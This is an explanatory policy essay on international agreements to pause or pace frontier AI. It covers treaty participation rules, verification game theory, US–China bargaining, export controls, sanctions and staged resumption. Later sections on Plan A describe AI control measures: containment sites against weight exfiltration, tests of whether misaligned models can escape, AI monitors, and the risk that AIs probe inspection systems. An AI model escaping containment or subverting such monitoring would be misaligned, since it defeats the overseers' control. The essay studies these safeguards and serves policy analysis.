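A minimum participation rule specifies which states, or how many, must join before a treaty takes effect. Most successful treaties have had less demanding rules than the test ban.

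| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| NPT | The same three and any 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | At least 11, covering two-thirds of world consumption of the listed chemicals in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
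| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |

A treaty that takes effect without every state can put pressure on those outside it. The Clinton administration overcame Senate opposition to the Chemical Weapons Convention partly by warning that the United States would have no say in important decisions if the treaty began without it. China and France joined the NPT only in 1992, after most of the world had joined. Johnson argues that the NPT would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities.

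The Montreal Protocol's rule for taking effect was based on how much of the problem its members accounted for. India, which was planning to produce more ozone-depleting chemicals, at first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The protocol took effect anyway, and India joined in 1992, after the members added financial help for poorer countries.

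An easier rule for entry into force doesn't guarantee that the most important states join. If the nuclear test ban treaty had needed ratification by only 80% of its 44 listed states, it would have qualified to enter into force in 2012, when Indonesia became the 36th to ratify. But it would have bound only three of the nine nuclear-armed states, Russia, Britain and France, and Russia might later have withdrawn.

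### Why a strict rule can help

No world government exists to force states to join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studied self-enforcing agreements, which survive even though each state acts only in its own interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such agreements often achieve little. According to *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, a group of members is usually considered stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

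Suppose each of ten identical states can reduce pollution at a cost of 10, and each reduction is worth 3 to every state. No state would act alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 3. If four acted together, each would gain 12 and pay 10. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then gain only 9 each at a cost of 10, so they would stop too. But a fifth state would gain 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining, after paying its own cost. The agreement therefore stops at four members, each better off by 2, although every state would be better off by 20 if all ten took part.

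Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. A state that stays out can no longer benefit from the others' efforts, so it gets nothing instead of 20 and has good reason to join. But any one state can now block the treaty, perhaps because its legislature is hostile or it wants to be paid for its consent.

The rule also works only if the other states would abandon the agreement when one refuses to join. If nine states went ahead without the tenth, each of the nine would still be better off by 17, while the tenth would gain 27 without contributing anything. A state that expects the others to go ahead will therefore stay out, regardless of the treaty's terms.

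In this example, every state that reduces pollution helps by the same amount. Controlling an infectious disease is different because one country's failure can undo the others' work. *The Corona-Pandemic* describes how a country that relaxes its controls and causes an outbreak endangers all the rest. Economists call such cases weakest-link goods because the result depends on whoever contributes least. Smallpox, for example, threatened people everywhere until Somalia, the last country with natural infections, stopped its outbreak in 1977.

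As with smallpox eradication, one state's refusal could defeat a hold on AI, because a single uncontrollable superintelligence could endanger everyone, however many states had stopped. Covering two-thirds of the world's computing power would not be enough if someone could build such a system with the rest. But smallpox could spread in any country, while few states can train frontier AI, so a hold needs all of those few states and can begin without most of the others.

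The weakest-link argument does not justify letting every member of the agreement block resumption. A small state with no AI industry may deserve a say because its people share the risk, but a hold can work without giving that state a veto.

### How verification changes the choice

The table shows the results when two hypothetical AI powers, A and B, each choose to hold or scale. A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented.

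| Without verification | B holds | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A scales | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by scaling and 3 by holding. If B scales, A gets 1 by scaling and 0 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by scaling, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both scale and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that inspectors detect a violation in time for the other state to start scaling too, which leaves the violator with only the payoff of 1 from an ordinary race. The violator's average payoff falls to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The state that held back gets 0.8 on average.

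| With 80% detection | B holds | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A scales | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Holding is now the best choice if the other side holds. Scaling is still slightly better if the other side scales, so both could remain stuck in a race. But with these numbers, A should hold as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will. *Earth stewardship* describes the same change for climate policy, where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem if each country prefers to do its part provided most others commit to doing theirs.

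Inspectors must catch a larger share of violations when a violator has more to gain. If a government thinks winning the race would be worth 4, the agreement is stable as long as inspectors catch more than a third of violations in time. If it thinks winning would be worth 10, inspectors must catch more than 78%. In the earlier example of hidden data centres, a quarter were concealed too well ever to be found, so inspectors could catch at most 75%. That would be enough if the prize were worth 4, but not if it were worth 10.

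AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is plausible for a data centre where inspectors already work, but the difficult cases are data centres they don't know about.

A change of beliefs could have the same effect as better inspections. A government that expected the winner to lose control of its AI might place no value on winning, and would then prefer to hold off as long as its rival did, even without inspectors. But a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review says Chinese officials would first need to be persuaded that AI safety is not just a way to hold China back.

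Verification helps much less when a state complies but refuses to let others resume. Inspectors would find nothing wrong in its data centres. They could reassure a government that refused because it feared cheating, but not one that wanted greater concessions or no resumption at all.

### Which states could block an agreement today

The United States and China are the most obvious states whose refusal could block an agreement. mtslive's *America First* argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and considers whether it could therefore slow down alone. It could for a while, but Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are only about seven months behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also warns against relying on the US lead in AI testing and safeguards, because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power.

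Other states matter because of the chips they make or own. The table covers these states and the two leaders, using MIRI's account of the supply chain.

| State | Why its refusal would matter |
|---|---|
| United States | Leading AI developers and most designers of AI chips |
| China | Developers close behind, and a growing chip industry |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI processors |
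| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the specialised memory |
| Other states with many AI chips | They could train models with chips they already have |

The Netherlands could not build a superintelligence by itself any time soon, but it could sell its chipmaking machines to a state outside the agreement. MIRI thinks that if the main suppliers joined the agreement alongside the United States and China, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and its existing chips would gradually wear out.

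Published model weights increase the number of states whose refusal can block everyone, because a state that can't afford to train a capable model from scratch can download one and train it further.

The list also grows as training requires less compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the invented figure used earlier, and that requirement falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how many H100s it would take to finish the training in a year, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, and what the chips would cost at their 2025 price.

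| Years of progress | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 317,000 | $9.9 billion |
| 1 | 106,000 | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | 11,700 | $370 million |
| 5 | 1,300 | $41 million |

At first, only a few governments would probably spend that much. After five years, almost any government could afford the chips, though it would still need a seller and people who knew how to use them. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to overcome its disadvantage through better methods, but warns that such projects become harder to stop the longer an agreement is delayed.

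An agreement that needed only two states, each 95% likely to join, would have a 90% chance of getting both. If delay raised the number to ten, the chance of getting them all would fall to 60%. The list of required states would also need updating after the agreement began. The 44 states that must ratify the test ban treaty come from reactor lists of 1995 and 1996, and include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a research reactor but no weapons programme. A list of AI powers fixed in 2026 could similarly leave out a state that became dangerous in 2029.

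A formula based on the number of AI chips in each country would keep the list of states covered by the agreement current. But if the same formula decided whose consent was needed to resume scaling, every state that bought enough chips would gain a veto. The agreement could avoid this by applying its limits to every state able to build dangerous AI while giving only a few of them the power to block a change.

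## Persuading or pressing a refusing state

When a hold on AI depends on a handful of states, other states can focus their efforts on those few governments. They can pay a refusing state to join, reassure it, or penalize it for refusing. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a joint hold was worth 3 to each AI power. A government that thinks winning the race would be worth 10 would therefore need an extra 7 for joining, a penalty of 7 for refusing, or a combination of the two that adds up to 7.

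Payments also lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating. With a prize of 10, inspectors had to catch more than 78% of violations. If members receive benefits worth 2 and lose them when caught, 64% is enough. Inspectors could reach that rate even if a quarter of hidden data centres were impossible to find.

### Benefits and access

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Most countries have few AI chips, so cheap and reliable access to existing models may be worth more to them than a remote chance of building their own. China has its own models, so the same offer would probably do little to persuade it.

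The state that refuses to stop could also be the United States. Scher and Thiergart imagine a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then make a deal in which Chinese monitors mainly check that American progress is slow. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth.

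Some benefits offered to a refusing state make an agreement harder to enforce. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up during a pause, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving the state chips is therefore risky, and nobody can take back model weights once they are shared. Access to models that run in monitored data centres is safer because the host can cut it off, but the recipient may object to it for that reason.

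Payment could also persuade a state that keeps its promises but withholds consent to resume scaling. But other states would then ask for the same payment. Setting the benefits by a formula in the original agreement would leave less to negotiate later.

### Guarantees and a pause as a first move

A government may refuse because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But the gains from overwhelming power might far outweigh that damage, and even a sincere president's successor might not share the commitment. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible.

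They doubt that any of this would fully reassure a government that was certain America would gain such power and use it. Real governments are less certain, so partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

Governments have historical reasons to distrust guarantees. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own bombs. Guarantees are less important during a hold, when nobody is supposed to be gaining overwhelming power, but they would matter more once scaling resumed.

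Lifland hopes that a domestic pause would show China that the United States is serious. Such gestures had mixed results during the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By then the two governments were on much better terms, and both were worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up.

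A leader that pauses first may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source runs out after the leader stops, so the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. The 81% is an output of the model, and nobody has measured it. In the same model, some domestic rules that make the leader safer can raise the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing, because the two may draw level just when AI is most dangerous.

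A company's call for a pause is a much weaker signal. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company released two frontier models five days later, and that its engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency with offensive hacking. If the American government ordered a pause that obviously hurt American companies, it would be harder to dismiss.

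### Export controls as leverage

Restricting chip exports slows a holdout's AI development. The exporting government can also offer to lift the restrictions in return for an agreement. It can't fully pursue both aims, since controls that it will never relax are no use in bargaining. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing controls strictly, and expects a policy somewhere between the two.

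The best available test of this leverage came in 2025 and did not go well for Washington. In April the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and by late May it had also restricted chip-design software and aircraft parts. It soon agreed to ease the software and aircraft restrictions. Fortune (2025) reports that officials defended this as necessary to get China to loosen its own controls on rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and defence companies need. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, likewise thinks that fear of China's rare-earth controls pushed Washington towards a technology truce. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), by the end of the year the administration was holding back new controls and sanctions to preserve the truce, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage.

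That December, Trump allowed more advanced chips to be sold to China. The Carnegie Endowment could not identify anything he had received in return. The Chinese government had also signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign chips fill the gaps. Offering chips gives little leverage in negotiations if China can get them without conceding anything, and even less if it is trying to do without them.

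Leverage also weakens with use. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own faster. The bans are not the only cause, since China wanted its own chip industry long before them. Still, a threat to withhold chips will probably be stronger in 2027 than in 2032.

### The throttling proposal

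Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose that the United States offer China a mutual deal on pacing and be prepared to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses. Writing in October, after several AI companies' leaders had called for a slowdown, they argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

The proposal needs both a threat and an offer. If Washington only threatened, China would be held back by either American controls or a treaty, and it might choose the controls to keep its freedom to race. If Washington only made an offer, China could turn it down and catch up while American companies slowed themselves. A throttle is also easier to bargain with than a ban, because a government can tighten it gradually and loosen it again.

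Goldstein and Salib's objection to permanent second place follows from an argument they made a year and a half earlier in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They compared the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib concluded that a truce makes most sense when the two countries are close to level. They suggested a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally.

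The United States and China may be most willing to agree when neither is ahead. But *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that cheating is more dangerous when they are level, because a violator needs less time to pull ahead. An agreement that gave China parity would need much better inspections than one that kept it behind.

The United States could use chip sales as leverage over China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes exporting chips only as good as China's own best ones and limiting the number sold, to preserve a fixed American advantage. To support an agreement, the United States could instead raise the limit each time inspectors confirmed that China was complying, and lower it if they lost access. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s by April 2026, so they evidently still want chips that the United States could withhold.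 The Chinese government could respond by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

### Is there a deal that both governments could accept?

Friedman doubts that *AI 2040: Plan A* offers terms on which both countries could agree. The plan gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these concessions would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification can't solve this, because it can only show whether governments are keeping to the terms. Astral Codex Ten argues that China should welcome Plan A because it is losing the race and the plan would enforce a tie. That argument supports Friedman's point about how the plan would look to Americans.

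A small bargaining model shows when he is right. Suppose the winner of the race would get 100 and the loser nothing, while an agreement would divide the 100 between them. Suppose also that the American government puts its chance of winning at 80% and the Chinese government puts its own at 40%. At least one of them must be overconfident, as rivals often are. The race may also end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

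| Chance of disaster, as both governments see it | Least the United States would accept | Most China would let the United States have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 60 | None |
| 10% | 72 | 64 | None |
| 20% | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| 40% | 48 | 76 | 28 |

With these numbers, a deal becomes possible only when both governments put the chance of disaster above about 17%. Friedman is therefore right that a shared danger does not guarantee a bargain, though a large enough danger can create one. At the roughly 10% that many experts estimate, a deal would be possible only if the governments also became less confident of winning.

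Pressure on China widens the room for a deal less than one might expect. If chip controls lead the United States to put its chance of winning at 90% and China to put its own at 30%, the range of possible deals at a 20% risk of disaster runs from 72 to 76. The United States would get a better deal, but the range is no wider than before. Throttling widens it only by making the lack of a deal worse in itself. If China would lose 10 from a trade conflict and the United States 5, the range runs from 59 to 78. But both sides would have to believe that Washington would accept its loss.

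Friedman adds that a bargain acceptable today may stop being acceptable if technology, leaders or the balance of power change. He also thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international consortium that exposed sensitive research, limited their military and weakened the Party's control. Such a government places a value above zero on losing the race, which leaves even less room for a deal. He would start with smaller exchanges, including export-control relief that depends on China's conduct.

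### What Chinese authors say they want

Chinese commentators mostly object to rules that would lock in an American lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who see American calls to slow down and to keep going as two ways of containing China. They ask for coordination between major economies and "open, inclusive governance", and warn against splitting the world's AI supply chain. Using chip controls as a threat would confirm their suspicions, but a written offer to lift the controls would address one of their main complaints.

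The Fudan authors insist that states must be involved, because countries may use a pause that relies on companies against their rivals. They also note that Anthropic's limits on military use mainly protect Americans. They doubt that anyone can yet verify a pause, and expect thousands of small developers to escape it. Their criticisms imply that a credible pause would need state enforcement and equal restrictions on the United States and China, but they don't say that China should accept one.

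Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more constructive in their paper on verification. They look for concrete commitments that each side could check through arrangements acceptable to both, and they want more testing before anyone decides which arrangements would work.

Cold War arms control may be an unhelpful model to cite to Chinese officials. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its author mentioned American–Soviet nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

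None of these statements commits the Chinese government to anything, and American hardliners would distrust a commitment anyway. A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations says that Beijing has long sought talks on AI safety but is not very willing to make and keep robust commitments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Washington think tank, believes that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. It argues that American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. That is a strong reason to reject an agreement based on promises. If inspectors could catch cheating in time, American negotiators would have much less need to guess at Beijing's motives.

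### How the ozone treaty combined pressure and payment

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a treaty that used trade limits and money together. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. The protocol also restricted trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Even Taiwan, which could not become a party, followed the rules to avoid the trade limits.

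The Montreal Protocol let poorer countries delay their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals by ten years. In 1990 its members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. The fund and the limits on trade with non-members arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join.

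AI chips have one thing in common with those chemicals. A few companies make nearly all of them, so members of an agreement could make life very difficult for a country that stayed outside. In most other ways the ozone problem was easier:

- American officials estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did so. A state that stops scaling alone may simply lose its lead.
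- Chemical companies could sell substitutes. There is no substitute for frontier AI that gives a government the same power without the same danger.
- Trade limits protected companies in member states from unregulated competitors. Chip export controls cost Nvidia sales, so it has reason to lobby against them.
- A country that joined five years late did limited damage to the ozone layer. One uncontrollable superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe.
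- Cheating shows up in the air. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The Montreal approach suits middle-sized holdouts better than the United States or China. A fund can pay for new refrigerators because their price is known, but it is much harder to pay a great power for giving up a chance to dominate its rivals. The members of an agreement that already included the United States and China could offer middle-sized countries computing access and refuse to sell them chips if they stayed out.

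### Sanctions

Scher and colleagues propose using diplomacy, visa bans and wider economic sanctions if export controls fail. These would put pressure on a refusing state even if it already had all the chips it needed.

Sanctions have a poor record when they demand a lot. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases and judged about a third at least partly successful, with better results for modest demands. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition of their study had counted as successes and accepted only five. Sanctions on oil and banking helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, which let it keep some enrichment. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has built dozens of nuclear bombs.

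A small holdout facing sanctions from both the United States and China would have few trading partners left. North Korea survived partly because China kept trading with it. Sanctions on China would hurt the countries imposing them far more than sanctions on a small state would, and China could retaliate.

### Sabotage and military force

If a project to build superintelligence continued despite every other measure, the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow narrow operations to disrupt, slow or stop it. These operations would target the project itself and could include corrupting a training run, seizing a shipment of chips or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. Scher and colleagues see a parallel with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

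Past operations against nuclear programmes have mostly just delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret nuclear programme. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor was more successful, because Syria never rebuilt it.

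Destroying AI chips might set a holdout back for longer than destroying centrifuges, provided the main chip-making states had stopped supplying it. But an attacker first has to find the chips, and copies of a model's weights can survive elsewhere. Force can also end inspections. After the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

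A treaty would not by itself make it lawful to attack a superintelligence project in a state that never joined. Members could agree in advance to accept operations on their own territory, but they can't consent for a non-member. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Without that approval, a government would have to argue that the project was as dangerous as an armed attack before the system existed.

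Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage alone would be enough to stop states from seeking dominance through AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival doing so would first quietly degrade its training runs and eventually attack its data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try. The threat is plausible because large data centres are easy to hit and depend on outside power. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test to mark the moment a project becomes intolerable, so a government might strike too early, or wait for proof until the project was finished. Its rival could also respond to the threat by hiding and protecting its data centres, which would make both verification and sabotage harder.

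The AI Futures Project would build the threat into the agreement. Under Plan A, some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each government could destroy the other's computers without bombing the other's homeland. A LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that a country can carry out this threat only if it is willing to lose its own computing power in return. That might deter a dash for superintelligence, but few governments would make such a sacrifice over a small violation, such as locking out an inspector for a week. Expiring chip licences would suit small violations better. Friedman also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to host data centres that other countries might bomb.

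The most serious objection to force is that it could start a nuclear war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and even a limited attack could look like the beginning of a larger one. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely governments are to start a preventive war over AI.

Supporters of force reply that narrow operations, announced in advance and confined to AI equipment, would be less likely to escalate than a general threat of war. They also expect that the target would most likely be a smaller state facing both great powers, with little chance of winning a larger conflict. And they think even a terrible war would leave survivors, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone.

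The last reply persuades only people who already believe the project would probably end in catastrophe. The government under attack presumably believes its project is safe, or it would have stopped. It would see the attack as an attempt to keep it weak, and would decide how to retaliate accordingly.

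## Resuming in stages while some states remain outside

Governments could raise the limits a little at a time instead of keeping or dropping them all, and they might begin before every important state has joined. Finke envisages resumption as gradual increases in the training cap. A large enough increase would amount to ending the agreement.

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose building an agreement in stages, with governments' obligations getting stricter as trust grows. This differs from lifting limits in stages, where obligations loosen as evidence of safety accumulates. A government eager to scale might blur the two by presenting a successful hotline as progress towards resumption, even though a hotline doesn't show whether inspectors can find a forbidden training run.

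In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose a sequence for American companies that shows how limits could be lifted in stages. The government could begin with a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. When training resumed, companies would have to reserve perhaps 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish all the code and results from the safety research. Regulators would measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the shares. Eventually, independent assessors would limit the risk each company could take.

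None of this needs another country's consent. Lifland and colleagues want to move to international pacing as early as possible, because a country acting alone can keep such limits only while its lead lasts.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a holdout is seven months behind when the leader stops. At the leader's former speed, the holdout would take seven months to reach the point where the leader stopped. At half that speed it would take 14 months, and at a quarter of that speed it would take 28.

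A leader that resumes slowly can stay ahead for longer. The last column of the table shows how much progress, in months of work at its old speed, the leader would have to make over two years to finish two months ahead.

| Holdout's speed | Time to reach the frozen frontier | Progress the leader must make in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 months | 19 months' worth |
| Half | 14 months | 7 months' worth |
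| Quarter | 28 months | 1 month's worth |

At half speed, for example, the holdout makes 12 months' worth of progress in two years and ends up five months beyond the old frontier, so the leader must have advanced by seven months.

If talks failed and the United States followed Lifland's advice to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, its pace would depend on China's. American companies could slow down by only about a fifth if China kept going at full speed, but they could almost stop if China managed only a quarter of that speed.

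### What chip denial and security must achieve

Research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds more widely, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. To halve a holdout's research speed, other states would have to cut its computing power to a quarter of what it would otherwise have had. Reducing its speed to a quarter would require cutting its computing power to a sixteenth.

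Refusing to sell new chips takes a long time to have that effect. Suppose the holdout would normally double its chips every year and needs that growth to keep up its speed. If all its supplies stopped on the day the leader paused, it would still have the chips it already owned, and it would reach the frozen frontier in just under eight months instead of seven. It would take two years for its stock to fall to a quarter of what it had expected to have by then. Chip denial can therefore make a long wait possible only if it starts well before the hold, or if it also cuts off the computing that the holdout rents abroad.

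Better security could work faster. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower moves about half as fast when it has no new ideas to copy from the leader. But the leader's best existing models stay in use during a hold, so a holdout can still train its own models on their outputs. If it steals the weights, it catches up at once.

A longer wait requires better security. For a 90% chance of avoiding a theft for 14 months, the monthly risk must stay below 0.75%. For 28 months, it must stay below 0.4%. Parrack thinks leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves from a hostile state and would probably need government help. Until they have it, a plan that depends on a lead of 28 months, or even seven, is risky.

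### Raising the cap as coverage grows

While some states remain outside the agreement, its members could resume scaling in stages by raising the training cap each time more of the world's chips come under inspection. As the number of chips outside the agreement falls, outsiders have less chance to exploit the members' restraint.

At the computing speed Scher and colleagues assume, a holdout with 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. With 100,000 it could complete one of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 3,000 times the cap in the draft treaty. To train models at least as large, members would need a cap at least that high. But their cap also shouldn't exceed the largest run that developers know how to carry out safely. If the outsider's largest possible run is above that limit, members can't be sure of both staying ahead and staying safe. Wider coverage reduces what outsiders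 can train, and safety research raises what members can train safely, so both make it easier to resume scaling.

Staying ahead does little, however, to protect members from an outsider that loses control of what it builds.

Tying the cap to coverage also gives a government that wants more capable AI a reason to sign, because its signature brings the next increase closer, and gives a government that wants the hold to continue a reason to stay out. Members could avoid letting such a government delay the increase by counting only states with enough chips to matter.

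### Resuming only in verified sites

Members could instead allow large training runs only in data centres where inspectors can check the work, and keep the old cap everywhere else. They could open one site at a time, close it again if its monitoring failed, and learn how well the equipment performs before relying on it more widely.

Under Plan A, these sites would also have to keep the AI from getting out. According to Astral Codex Ten, their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. If the weights filled one terabyte and copying them had to take 20 years, a site could send out only about 1,600 bytes a second, or a few hundred words. That might be enough for a research project whose results people read carefully, but not for a service with millions of users. Models that serve the public would need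 other protection, such as checks for hidden data in their answers.

Site verification solves the problem of trust between member states, so they can take each next step together. It does not address chips in countries that refuse inspection, so members have to rely on chip controls and security to deal with those countries.

### Letting democracies go first

Amodei proposes that democratic countries coordinate with each other while seeking an arrangement with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he adds that the United States should pursue talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". A government agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period he suggests for using new models in AI research, so democracies could adjust their pace without negotiating a new agreement each time.

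Parrack thinks the United States has enough AI computing power to do this, because it has about nine times as much as China. If China devoted half its computing power to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else. Pacing might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace could avoid some of those setbacks.

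If extra chips made American research nearly twice as fast, the American lead should be growing quickly, yet it is still a matter of months. Copying may explain why, in which case better security would be worth more than extra chips. Or the chip advantage may only now be starting to matter, as AI takes over more of the research. That advantage would also shrink if the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

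### Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A's schedule is designed for an agreement that covers nearly all AI chips. Once the United States and China can account for those chips, they set a ceiling on capability and raise it together at the same rate. The AI Futures Project calls this its capability scaling strategy.

In the scenario, AI takes about five years to match top human experts. The ceiling then stays at that level for about five more years, until researchers are very confident that they can align a superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes the aim as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety.

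The evidence needed for an increase changes as AIs become more capable. Up to the level of top experts, safety depends mainly on control, meaning the AI could not escape or do great damage even if it tried. Researchers would test this by creating misaligned models under strict containment to see whether they could break out. Other AIs would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. None of this would contain a superintelligence, so the final increase depends on solving alignment.

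Regulators would have to make many difficult judgements about dozens of companies during the first five years. A simple halt would require much less of them. If they misjudged a model's ability to escape even once, the ceiling would already be too high.

Plan A also lets chips accumulate while governments hold capability back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to fuel that a spark could ignite. If the stock doubled every year, there would be eight times as many chips after a three-year hold, and a race that broke out then would be much faster. Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy a violator's data centres, but Forethought warns that detecting a violation within days might be too slow. By then, the violator could have finished its leap in capability or copied the weights elsewhere. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses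 in the inspection system, so Forethought proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work. Limiting chip production during the hold would reduce the danger more directly, but would leave people who use today's AI somewhat worse off.

### Slowing research by moving computing power

Governments could also control how fast scaling resumes by limiting the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen call this compute reallocation. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the shares for other research and for misuse monitoring each rise from 4% to 11%. The company keeps all its chips and earns more from customers.

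A share is easy to raise or lower, so it suits a gradual resumption. But a company could change it just as easily without permission, because chips that serve customers can quickly be switched to research. The method therefore depends on the audited reports of computing use that Lifland recommends.

By Parrack's figures, an American company that made the cut in this example would still have about as much research computing as a Chinese rival that made no cut, if both started with the same 66% share.

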